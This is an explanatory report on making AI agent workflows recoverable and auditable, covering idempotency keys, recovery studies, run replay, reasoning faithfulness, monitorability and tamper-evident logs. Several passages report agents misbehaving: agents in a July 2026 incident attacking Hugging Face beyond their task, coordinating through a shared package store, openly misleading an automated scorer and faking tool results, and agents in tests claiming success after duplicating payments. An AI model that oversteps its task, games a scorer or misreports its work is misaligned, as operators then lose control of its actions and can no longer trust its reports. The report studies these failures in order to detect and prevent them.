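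Waiting was a poor substitute for keys unless the delay had a short, known limit. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, a harness that waited up to an hour before checking produced exactly one effect in 84% of episodes and took 50 simulated minutes on average. A harness that attached keys automatically did so in 94% of episodes and took 1.5 simulated minutes on average.

The choice of harness made little difference, except for automatic retries, which many programs make when a request times out. When Li added these retries below the model, the share of episodes with the right result and no duplicate fell from 72% to 50%, because the program repeated the action before the model could check anything. The company should therefore switch off automatic retries for payments that carry no key.

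In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, agents reported that they had completed the task. These reports aren't necessarily dishonest, because an agent can't know about a late original or a double delivery, but the company can't use them to find double payments.

All these percentages come from episodes in which Li injected a fault, so they don't measure how often real payments go wrong. The services and their delays were artificial, and Li added the test with keys everywhere after registering the original plan. The instructions also told the agents to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates of late requests rose from 58% to 71% in the six models tested. The evidence for keys is still strong, because the proof explains why they should work and current models used them in the experiment when they could.

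### Suppressing duplicates is not recovery

A key can prevent a second payment without showing the company whether the first one went through. In the November 2026 preprint *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu tested these two functions separately. Xu built a runtime that records each action before sending it, attaches a stable key, and, after a crash, checks with the target service to find out what happened. Xu then injected faults into the full runtime and into versions with some parts missing.

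In 200 comparable trials with a crash after the action or a repeated request, the full runtime never repeated an effect. Each of three simpler versions repeated effects in 117 of them. Xu also tested a version that kept the record and the keys but didn't reconcile after a crash. It never repeated an effect either, but it couldn't determine the outcome in any of the 100 trials where the crash came after the action and before the record of its completion. The full runtime determined the outcome in all 100.

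Without reconciliation, the entry for invoice 17 would stay marked "payment started". The supplier might have the 4,800 euros, but the workflow couldn't send the notification or close the invoice, so suppressing duplicate payments would not be enough for it to recover.

This seems to conflict with Li's proposition that keys are sufficient, but Li's procedure keeps sending the request until the service confirms it, so each retry is also a way to find out the outcome. Xu's runtime reports an unfinished action as ambiguous and doesn't send it again. A key only makes retrying safe, and the harness still has to retry to learn whether the action succeeded.

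When Xu removed the record of actions, all 170 relevant trials left an effect that the runtime had not recorded as completed. Recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 when the record was kept. Xu removed several related functions at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

Some of the test actions were safe without a key because they changed a case only if it was still in the expected state. In a later round with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions never repeated one of these actions, because the service refused the second request. A payment system that refuses to pay an invoice already marked as paid would give similar protection, as long as it marks the invoice and makes the payment together.

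Xu's numbers are less precise than they look. The 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux reused 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases, so they aren't thousands of independent tests. Each trial ran on a single computer, against a small database that Xu controlled, and Xu didn't publish the code or full records with the preprint. A runtime that never checks an action's outcome also has no way to resolve uncertainty about it. The study clearly shows that a system can suppress duplicates and still fail to recover, but its results can't be used to predict how often a workflow connected to a real bank would get stuck.

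### Failures that nobody injected

Li and Xu both caused their failures deliberately. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines failures that occurred on their own in recorded runs of AppWorld, the set of simulated applications used in the earlier compaction tests. Agents in these runs write blocks of code, and one block can make several changes. If a block fails on its third change, the first two have already taken effect. The agent then usually rewrites the block and runs it again. An ordinary programming mistake can cause this even when no message is lost.

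In 13,988 runs, the researchers found 1,897 blocks that had failed after at least one call meant to change something. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent made the same calls again. The researchers sampled 200 cases from a slightly larger list, reran the recorded code, and compared the databases before and after each failure. They confirmed partial execution in 145 cases, and in 143 of these they could determine whether what the agent did next caused harm.

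Partial execution led to harm in 30 of the sampled cases, and the harm was still there at the end of each run. Weighting the sample to match the full list gives an estimate that 24.6% of confirmed partial executions led to lasting harm, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent duplicated an effect. In 4, it deleted existing content, such as the items in a shopping cart. In the other 6, it made a new change that was wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for.

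So a third of the harm was not duplication, and neither keys nor a monitor for repeated calls would reliably catch it. A simple rule that flagged repeated calls caught 75% of the duplications in the wider sample but only 41% of all the harm.

The 24.6% is not a forecast for current agents. Only 9 of the 200 cases came from models released in 2026, and 136 of the 145 confirmed cases concerned a shopping application. Two language models labelled the cases, although an author reviewed their disagreements and all the harmful cases. Some of the wrong orders may also have been ordinary planning mistakes that the failure didn't cause. But the study shows that agents can damage outside data while recovering from a simple error. The invoice workflow reduces this risk because only the harness sends payments, so rewritten code can't repeat a payment.

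### Where the key should come from

The model could create the key itself. In a pilot, Trofimov and Novikov had gpt-oss-20b give every action an identifier, and a wrapper returned the stored result if the same identifier appeared again. This didn't detectably reduce harm. When the model rewrote failed code, it gave the same action a new identifier, so the wrapper carried it out again. The pilot had only 17 cases and one small model, and the agents in LIMBO did much better.

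Even so, a newer model can be misled. Liu and colleagues gave models a valid key and clear rules for using it, then added an invalid key to the prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna retried correctly with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly every time, but the company still has no reason to let a payment depend on the model choosing the right key.

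Another option is to calculate the key from the content of the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a period of time:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{action type},\ \text{content},\ \text{time period})$$

The same inputs always give the same key, but a retry may have different inputs. If the model rewords the payment description, or the retry happens just after a new period starts, the key changes and the bank pays twice. Different payments can also get the same key. If the supplier sends two invoices for 4,800 euros and the requests look identical, the bank may treat the second request as a repeat and never pay that invoice.

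Trofimov and Novikov checked how such keys would have performed in the 30 harmful recoveries. The keys would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 cases, depending on which parts of the request they compared. They would not have done so in any of the 6 cases where a first-time change was wrong, since there was nothing earlier to match. In 30 episodes, the keys would also have matched actions that the task required. For example, an agent that had emptied a cart needed to add the same product again.

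The harness should therefore create the key from something that identifies the obligation, such as the company's own invoice number, and reuse it for every retry. Some double payments are still possible. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that a key can't stop two requests with different keys from spending the same money. If the supplier sends invoice 17 twice and the company registers the copy as invoice 31, both payments will go through unless matching the invoices to the purchase order exposes the copy.

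Keys also don't help if the service ignores them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) attached keys to every action that changed something in 12 workflows, but only three of the services used them to detect repeats. The share of trials with a duplicate fell only from 53.3% to 45.4%. In another test, with two commercial models, every service honoured the keys. Among trials where the model could complete the task without a fault, successful recovery after a lost acknowledgement rose from 33% to 97%.

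A key for a single call also can't repair a larger change that stopped halfway. When Sah and colleagues interrupted four such changes, retrying never led to recovery, with or without keys. Checking before retrying led to recovery in about 26% of trials, and every recovery was in the one workflow where the agent could see what was already finished and continue from there.

A tool's description often doesn't show which protection the tool offers. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as safe to repeat, but only as a hint. Trofimov and Novikov examined how 98,291 tools use the protocol's standard labels and concluded that the labels can't fully express any of the guarantees a harness would need. The company therefore has to read the bank's documentation before the first payment to find out how long the bank keeps keys and what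 its status lookup can establish.

### Holding actions back

The company can also delay external effects until it is less likely to regret them. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that stages such effects, meaning that it releases them only after it has validated the task. For invoice 17, the harness would put the transfer in an outbox, a table of pending actions. If the supplier corrects the purchase order an hour later, the harness can remove the transfer before any money moves.

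Staging prevents premature actions, but the bank can still fail to reply when the harness releases the transfer. *Cordon* therefore gives each staged effect an idempotency key for its release.

Staging also doesn't work if a later step needs the result of the staged action. If the notification to the supplier has to quote the bank's reference, the harness can't hold back both messages and release them together. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent negotiating for a user, which can't learn how the other side will react until it sends an offer.

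### Undoing what went through

The harness may be able to compensate for an action that has already gone through. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the saga method from databases to AI agents, so that if the work fails partway, the system runs a compensating action for each completed step. Atomix, another system for agents, runs these compensating actions in reverse order of dependency, according to *Janus* (2026). If the company paid invoice 17, notified the supplier, and then discovered that the chairs never arrived, it would first correct the notification and then ask for the 4,800 euros back.

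A refund request is another external effect, so it needs its own record and key and can also time out. The harness should send it only after establishing that the payment went through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* adds that compensation can fail, cost money or remain incomplete. Even after a refund, the company has still spent the money twice for a while, so Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

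Some actions have no compensation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. Its example is an email, which nobody can unsend. The company can send a correction, but the supplier may already have shipped another order because of the first message, and the harness cannot reverse that shipment.

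Staging and compensation both fail if the harness has to act early to get information and can't undo the action. The harness can then only limit the number of such actions and run them as late as possible. In the invoice workflow, this means sending the email only after the bank has confirmed the transfer.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made by themselves in simulated environments. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved from the environments' code that no available action could fix 15, and couldn't determine whether the other 57 were fixable. They chose the errors to cover different types, so these numbers don't show how common irreparable errors are in practice.

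Their results also suggest that agents are poor at cleaning up after mistakes. When 12 models took over just after such an error, the best completed only 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with repair instructions. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own tests left the original error, in some cases a duplicate payment, in place. The company should therefore compare the harness's record with the bank statement every day, which would reveal a second transfer of 4,800 euros even if the agent had reported success.

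## What a replay of recorded steps can show

Months after the company paid invoice 17, an auditor asks why it sent 4,800 euros to that account. The auditor may want to know what happened in the run, what the workflow would do if it ran again on the same invoice, or what it would have done if one artifact had been different. Each question needs different evidence.

The auditor replays the run to find out what happened. The replay reuses the recorded answers, so the auditor sees the text the model received in step 3, the proposal it returned, and the manager's approval. Repeating the replay would give the same result, so it provides no evidence about how reliable the model is.

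To find out what would happen if the workflow ran again, the company has to make fresh model calls, and one isn't enough because the answers can vary. Suppose the company repeats the match 20 times and the model picks order 2231 every time. If the model picks a different order with probability $q$, the chance of 20 matching answers in a row is

$$(1-q)^{20}$$

At 95% confidence, 20 runs without an error rule out only error rates above about 14%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 such runs. The repeated runs must also use the documents as they were at the time of the original run (revision 2 of the order, even if revision 3 now exists) and the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

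To answer a "what if" question, the company branches the run, which ActiveGraph calls forking. It changes one thing at a chosen event and continues from there with fresh calls. ActiveGraph can then list which objects and links differ between the original and the branch. When the branch makes live model calls, some of these differences might have appeared without the change, so Nakajima goes too far in treating them as its consequences. The company therefore also needs branches in which it changes nothing.

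| Question about invoice 17 | What the company runs | What answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | One replay, with no new calls | The recorded inputs, outputs and approval |
| What would happen if it ran again? | Many fresh runs on the original documents | How often the results agree, with a margin of error |
| What if the match record had named another order? | Many branches with the altered record and as many with the original | The difference in outcomes between the two groups |

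Fresh runs and branches must not reach the real bank, so the harness has to replace the payment step with a simulation.

### Tracing a claim to its source

ActiveGraph's demonstration run, which has 671 events and 103 prerecorded model responses, researches companies for investors. It generates questions about each company, searches a set of documents, extracts claims with supporting evidence, looks for contradictions and risks, and writes a memo. For three companies, the runtime used the log to build 93 objects and 76 links between them. The objects include 24 questions, 9 documents, 25 claims and 25 pieces of evidence.

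One of the claims is that Northwind Robotics' third-quarter revenue grew 28% in a year to $42 million. The claim's record lists the function that created it, the event that triggered this function, and the model request that produced the claim. The claim also links to the question it addresses, the document it comes from, and the evidence for it.

A reader can also follow the triggers back to the start of the run. For example, event 7 in the log is a request to the model for research questions. Event 4, which created the company's entry, triggered that request, and event 2, in which the user set the goal, triggered event 4. Event 7 also includes the model's name, the temperature setting and a hash of the prompt.

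This makes the revenue claim easy to check. The reader opens the linked document and looks for the $42 million and the previous year's figure, which should be about $32.8 million if revenue grew 28%. But the trail would be just as complete if the model had misread the document. Nakajima doesn't claim that ActiveGraph makes agents more accurate, and he doesn't compare its results with any other system's.

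The links also differ in reliability. The runtime records which event triggered a function, so that link is as reliable as the runtime. A link stating that a piece of evidence supports a claim is a judgment, made by the model if the model chose the evidence. The auditor has to read the evidence to check that judgment.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) presents another system with traceable records, a runtime for agents that work for weeks or months. The runtime's log stores every model call, tool call, safety decision and delegation to another agent in a tree, with the user's or scheduler's request at the root. An operator can trace any fact in the agent's memory to the work cycle that created it.

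Brady ran one agent for one operator over 23 days and collected 24,035 log entries. The system also wrote 494 narrative entries, in which a model describes what happened and what worked or failed. The narratives are easier to read than the log, but they are a model's account of the work, so an auditor should use them to find the relevant log entries and rely on the log entries themselves. Brady presents the deployment as an illustration and doesn't claim it proves the design works in general.

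Some systems are "auditable" in a narrower sense. *AgentR* (Samanta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow for literature reviews that stores the result of each stage. The part it calls auditing mostly records the tokens, price, response time and charge for each model call. A reader could check a bill against these entries but would have to open the stored assessment to see why the system rated a paper as relevant.

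### The argument from a complete record

The case for auditing a workflow through its record comes down to a short argument:

1. Each step receives only inputs that the harness has recorded.
2. The record is complete, meaning that it contains everything each step received and returned.
3. Therefore, an auditor can inspect everything that passed between the steps.

The argument also assumes that the auditor can read and understand what is in the record. In practice, any of these assumptions can fail.

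Shared files can break the rule that steps receive only recorded inputs. Suppose the company processes several invoices in parallel, and all the runs share a folder of supplier notes. The run for invoice 12 writes "new account confirmed" in a note, and step 3 for invoice 17 reads it. If the model opens the note with a tool that the harness logs, the log contains the text, though perhaps not which run wrote it. If the step's code reads the file directly, the log contains nothing about the note.

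ActiveGraph prohibits such direct reading but relies on strict replay to catch it. If the note hasn't changed, the replay reads it again, produces the same events, and passes. A successful replay is therefore good evidence that the company can reproduce the run, but weaker evidence that the run had no unrecorded inputs. The company could repeat the replay on a machine without the shared folder, or give each step access only to the files on its input list.

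A much larger case of unexpected sharing occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but they shared a store of software packages, and about 1,200 of them used it as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

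Each agent's transcript included the messages it had read, so the problem was mostly that the runs weren't kept separate, not that inputs weren't recorded. An auditor with only one agent's transcript could see a message but would need another transcript to find out who wrote it and why.

Tools raise a similar problem because many of them keep state. In step 3, the supplier database might return "account verified" because an employee, another program or an earlier step set that field. The workflow's log records the answer but not what set the field, and the auditor can find that out only if the database keeps its own log.

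Memory systems can also make it hard to establish what a model received. Springdrift assembles a new context for each cycle from its stores and, by default, limits the assembled background to 8,000 characters by cutting the less important parts. It also gives stored facts less weight as they age. A fact with initial confidence $c_0$ has, after $t$ days, the confidence

$$c_t = c_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

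where $h$ is 30 days by default. A fact that started at 0.8 is therefore down to 0.4 after a month. An auditor who rebuilt the context from the same stores today could get different text from what the model saw at the time. The harness can avoid this by saving the exact text of every request.

Even if the company's log contains every byte that passed from step 2 to step 3, the auditor may not be able to read all of it, because the harness may have passed along OpenAI's encrypted reasoning. To prevent this, the company can start each step as a new conversation that contains only readable artifacts, though the model may then have to work some things out again. The company should also keep its own copies of conversations stored by the provider. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, so an auditor who arrives months later might find only an identifier for a deleted response.

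Readable text can also mean more to a model than to a person. The first message on the agents' board was a string of abbreviations asking for help with a task. METR often saw other agents understand such messages at once, though it had thought this one would be difficult for them without more context. The agents may have understood because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, which would not require a secret code. The investigators took "PHASEONE" for a phase of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

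In the invoice workflow, a match record might contain the phrase "usual treatment applied", which the model interprets the same way every time but the auditor can't interpret. To test for this, a person can rewrite the record in plain words with the same facts, and the company can branch the run from the rewritten record. If the next step's proposals change more often than in unaltered branches, the original wording conveyed something the rewrite left out.

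A workflow can come close to satisfying the argument's premises if its harness logs every tool result, saves each request in full, and passes only plain text between steps. The auditor can then inspect what passed between steps, but not the computation within them. For step 3, the log contains a request and a proposal, but not the calculations that produced the proposal. Smaller steps give the auditor more points to inspect, but the log still doesn't record the computation within each model call.

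### Why a stated reason may not be the operative one

The payment proposal for invoice 17 might give a reason for choosing the account, such as "matches the supplier database". The model generated that reason the same way it generated the rest of the proposal. It may have picked the account because an email from the supplier asked for it, and the database may have had no influence. Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

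Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether dividing a question into parts makes the reasoning more faithful. One of their questions was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. They compared three ways of answering:

- The model reasons step by step in one continuous text and then answers.
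- The model writes subquestions, such as when each band formed, and answers them in one continuous text.
- The model writes the subquestions, and separate calls answer each one without seeing the original question. A final call receives the question and the list of subanswers.

In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model's accuracy fell with all three methods, and the researchers never found it mentioning the suggestion in its reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed what changed the answer. Accuracy fell least when separate calls answered the subquestions, probably because those calls usually didn't see the suggestion.

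In another experiment, the researchers inserted a mistake into one step of the reasoning, had the model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been relying on its written reasoning.

| Method | Correct answers in normal conditions | Loss of accuracy after a wrong suggestion | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake |
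|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate calls | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 33.6% |

Using separate calls lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but accuracy was still slightly above the 79.7% the model reached when it was given worked examples and answered without written reasoning. As in a bad handover, the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that could not be answered without the missing context, got no answer, and repeated the question.

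The methods rank differently in the two experiments. Splitting a question into subquestions within one text made the model much more sensitive to inserted mistakes than step-by-step reasoning did, but also more easily swayed by a wrong suggestion. A model can therefore depend on its written reasoning while something it never mentions shapes that reasoning. In the invoice workflow, the proposal might depend heavily on the match record even though the match was influenced by an email that the record doesn't mention.

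The 9.6% figure may understate how much the model relied on step-by-step reasoning. If the model noticed the inserted mistake and corrected it in a later step, its answer would stay the same even though it had used the reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can directly observe a model's actual reasoning and compare it with the text. They tested one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, with 1,200 multiple-choice questions, so their percentages don't apply to current models. The suggestion experiment still clearly shows that a plausible explanation can leave out something that influenced the answer.

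Radhakrishnan and colleagues trace the idea of separate calls to Stuhlmüller's 2018 "factored cognition" hypothesis that people can divide tasks into small, mostly independent parts. Ought's proposal to supervise the process builds on the same kind of division. In the invoice workflow, a supervisor following Ought's approach would judge the match itself by comparing it with the invoice and the order, without needing to wait to see whether the supplier complained about the payment.

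Ought's approach requires steps that a person can judge and intermediate text that means what it appears to mean. Training can undermine the second requirement, as in Ought's example of MuZero. If the company trained the models for steps 2 and 3 together and rewarded them only for a correct final payment, the match record could come to contain whatever wording helped the step 3 model, whether or not a person could understand it. A company that uses ready-made models and passes plain text between them avoids this risk, though it doesn't control how the provider trained those models.

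Written reasoning can help people detect misconduct even when nobody can confirm that the reasoning is faithful. Researchers call this property monitorability. For example, in the transcripts from July 2026, many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One called it "outside intended scope" and then decided to continue because the task was impossible and "peers [were] doing it". The agents also wrote openly about misleading the automated scorer, and seemed to assume that it wouldn't have access to their reasoning. METR doesn't know why, but suggests that the reason may be related to OpenAI's efforts to avoid training on reasoning text.

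An admission like this is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, but it couldn't rule out clearer cases that its search had missed. Even an exhaustive search would cover only what the agents wrote. If the reasoning for invoice 17 included "the supplier's email says to hurry, skip the account check", the auditor would have good grounds to investigate, but the model may have skipped the check for that reason without writing it down.

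### Editing an artifact to test a reason

The company can insert a mistake into its own workflow to test whether step 3 takes the amount from the match record. It branches the run of invoice 17 just after step 2. In 20 branches, it leaves the record unchanged, and in another 20, it changes its total from 4,800 to 4,600 euros. It then counts how many branches in each group propose an amount other than 4,800 euros.

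Suppose one of the unchanged branches does so, compared with 18 of the edited ones. The estimated effect of the edit is

$$\frac{18}{20} - \frac{1}{20} = 0.85$$

or 85 percentage points, so step 3 clearly depends on the total in the record. If only two of the edited branches proposed a different amount, step 3 would mostly be getting the amount from somewhere else, probably the invoice data from step 1.

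That wouldn't necessarily be a fault. If the amount is 4,600 euros in the record but 4,800 on the invoice, a good step 3 should detect the conflict and refer it to a person. The company therefore has to read the proposals as well as count them. A workflow in which every step copies the previous one would score highest on this test, even though it would pass on every error.

An unchanged result is harder to interpret than a changed one. If the total appears in both the match record and the invoice data, the model may use either, so editing only one may not change the proposal even though it depends on having at least one of them. The company can test for this by editing both together. An edit can also make a record look odd, which may lead the model to check it more carefully than an ordinary one.

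The company needs two kinds of edit to test the model's stated reason for choosing the account. In one set of branches, it changes the fact cited in the proposal, for example by replacing the account number in the database result. If the model still proposes the same account and gives the same reason, that reason probably wasn't why it chose the account. In another set, the company removes something the proposal doesn't mention, such as the supplier's email. If the model then proposes a different account much more often than in the unaltered branches, the email affected its choice.

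The second kind of edit is harder to plan because the company first has to guess what influenced the payment. A typical invoice comes with a scan, an order, several messages and perhaps notes from earlier payments, and the company can't test every sentence. It could start with text that outsiders wrote, since a supplier or a fraudster can use it to influence the payment.

### What METR could reconstruct

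The investigation of OpenAI's agents was an attempt to answer the auditor's questions on a very large scale. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report.

The investigators had two main sets of records. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries that made up the 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, containing the agents' actions and unsummarized reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

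The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by running a date command, and checked the method against 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI.

With both sets of records, METR could often establish who had written a message, who had read it, and what the reader did next. For example, it traced how agents adopted personal mailboxes. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody posted in it. About five hours later, another agent created one because the main list had become too crowded. Subsequently, an agent opened another agent's mailbox seven minutes after it was created, described the arrangement in its reasoning as a new convention, and created its own.

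The evidence for copying is strong in that last case because the transcript shows the agent reading, reasoning and acting, in that order. METR also believes that the second agent invented its mailbox independently. This is less certain because it depends on the agent not having seen the first mailbox, and some activity is missing from the transcripts.

METR measured how much was missing by looking for the action that wrote each of 100 messages drawn at random from the board. It found the exact action for 93, attributed another six to an agent or an agent's script without finding the action, and couldn't trace one. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one untraced message in 100 is compatible with about 5% of all the board's messages being untraceable. The test also covers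 only this board, and agents sometimes communicated elsewhere.

The same test had earlier exposed a serious gap in the transcripts. On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 and could trace just 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6, and its larger sample suggested that those 285 contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied the larger set, which also led to the discovery that some agents had faked tool results.

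The company could run a similar check on its payments by drawing 100 transfers at random from the bank statement and looking for the proposal, approval and payment entry for each. The sample has to come from the bank because a sample from the company's own log could never include a payment missing from that log.

Motives were much harder to establish than actions. METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in learning about or gaining access to the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and METR considers the two most common ones difficult to tell apart. The investigators also had no time to check the classifications in detail. The counts are therefore only indirect evidence of what caused the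 behaviour, since they record one model's interpretation of other models' written reasoning.

The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing, and in one case it didn't clearly say that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators checked samples but couldn't read most of the transcripts themselves. They acknowledge that they probably missed some errors and might not have noticed if the model had misled them. An auditor who used the invoice model to review its own payment records would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

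Some events remained unexplained even with nearly complete records. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know why.

The records also couldn't show what the agents would have done in different circumstances. The agent that continued because "peers" were doing the same might have stopped if it had seen no messages from them. A branched run without those messages could test this, but about 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

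The company could also lose access to its model, so it should run any fresh or branched tests of invoice 17 while the provider still offers that model.

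## Whether the record itself can be trusted

An auditor who relies on the company's log for invoice 17 assumes that the log is accurate, complete, unaltered and still available. A log can lack any one of these properties and still have the others.

| Property | Meaning | How the payment record of invoice 17 could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Every entry is true | The harness copied the account number from the proposal, but the bank sent the money to a different account |
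| Complete | Nothing relevant is missing | The manager refused the payment before approving it, and the log contains only the approval |
| Unaltered | Every entry is still as the harness wrote it | An employee later replaced the approver's name |
| Available | The auditor can still obtain and read the record | The company deleted the log after six months, and the auditor arrives in the ninth |

Software can show fairly easily whether anyone has altered a log. It is harder to establish whether the log was true and complete to begin with, and that depends mainly on who wrote it.

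### Three accounts of one payment

The agent, the harness and the bank each produce an account of the payment.

| Account | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message, "invoice 17 paid" | What the agent reported and which reason it gave | Whether any money moved |
| The harness's log | Which request the harness sent, when, and what reply it received | Whether the harness left anything out |
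| The bank's statement | How much money moved, when, and to which account | Who approved the payment and why |

The agent's message is the weakest evidence, since agents in Li's tests usually reported success even when they had duplicated an action. The bank's statement is the strongest evidence about the money because neither the agent nor the harness can write to it. But the auditor also needs the log to connect a transfer to an invoice and an approval.

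The company's daily comparison of the log with the statement should run in both directions, because only checking each log entry against the statement reveals recorded payments that never happened.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, builds this comparison into a rule for testing what a company claims about its agents. Before anyone opens the records, the company and the auditor agree on the policy, the period, the records, who writes each of them, and how to decide. The claim "a manager approved every payment in March" then gets one of three verdicts:

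- **Contradicted**, if even one payment has no approval in a complete approval log.
- **Supported**, if the bank statement covers all payments and each one has a matching approval.
- **Undecidable** in every other case.

Zhao proves that the workflow's own log can't support such a claim by itself. The log for March would be the same whether the manager approved every payment or the workflow also made an unapproved payment and left it out. An auditor who reads only the log therefore has to give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second.

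Zhao illustrates the rule with invented records of an agent that emails documents for a firm. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the firm's separate authorization server held no permission covering it. The firm's policy required such a permission, so this one email contradicted the claim. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour, so the verdict was undecidable. Similarly, if the company loses its approval records for one day, the auditor can't conclude that the manager never approved that day's payments.

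The company should therefore keep approvals in a system that the harness can read but not write to. Each approval should include the payee, account and amount, so that nobody can use it for a different payment.

### What harnesses leave out

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The records these frameworks keep can have gaps even if nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections of this or a similar kind occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the records still looked orderly.

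Of 365 records the researchers had not altered, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from one harness, SWE-agent.

Careful reading did little to expose false records. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people to spot the altered copies. The model that best separated altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. By majority vote, the three people who read each copy flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

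A second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the messages between harness and model, the programs that ran and the files that changed, from outside the harness. They then checked this log and the harness's record against each other. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. In 84 unaltered records, the only gaps it found were calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

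A log of the messages to the model isn't enough to detect false results if the harness also gives the model false information. The researchers built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The false result appeared in both records, and only the test program's exit code (the number it returns when it ends) exposed it. If the company's harness falsely reported to the model that the bank had confirmed a payment, the model provider's copy of the conversation would contain the same false report, and the company would need the bank's statement to detect it.

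The detection rates may not carry over to invoices, because these experiments covered programming tasks of at most seven minutes and the researchers made the alterations themselves. A second record should still have an advantage there, because the harness cannot write to it.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. Each entry gets a hash calculated from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

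$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\ e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the $n$th entry and $H$ is the hash function. A toy version starts from 0, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount in the entry, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose someone later changes the approved amount for invoice 17 from 4,800 to 8,400 euros.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed, 4,800 euros | 0 + 4,800 gives 800 | 800 |
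| 2. Approved, 4,800 euros | 5,600 + 4,800 gives 400 | 5,600 + 8,400 gives 000 |
| 3. Paid, 4,800 euros | 2,800 + 4,800 gives 600 | 0 + 4,800 gives 800 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 000 for the approval, but the log has 400. If the forger replaces 400 with 000, the hash of the payment entry no longer matches. Changing one entry therefore means replacing its hash and every later hash.

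The toy function is easy to defeat, because changing 4,800 to 5,800 leaves the last three digits the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces chains of this kind to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping digital documents, which predates AI agents.

The hash chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. If the log lists 4,800 euros but the harness sent 8,400, the chain still verifies. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by making a harness omit a reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28.

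It also doesn't prove that nothing is missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Someone could also delete the payment entry from the end of the example log, and the first two entries would still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that an auditor can't tell a shortened log from one that was always short unless they know the latest hash and the number of entries from another source.

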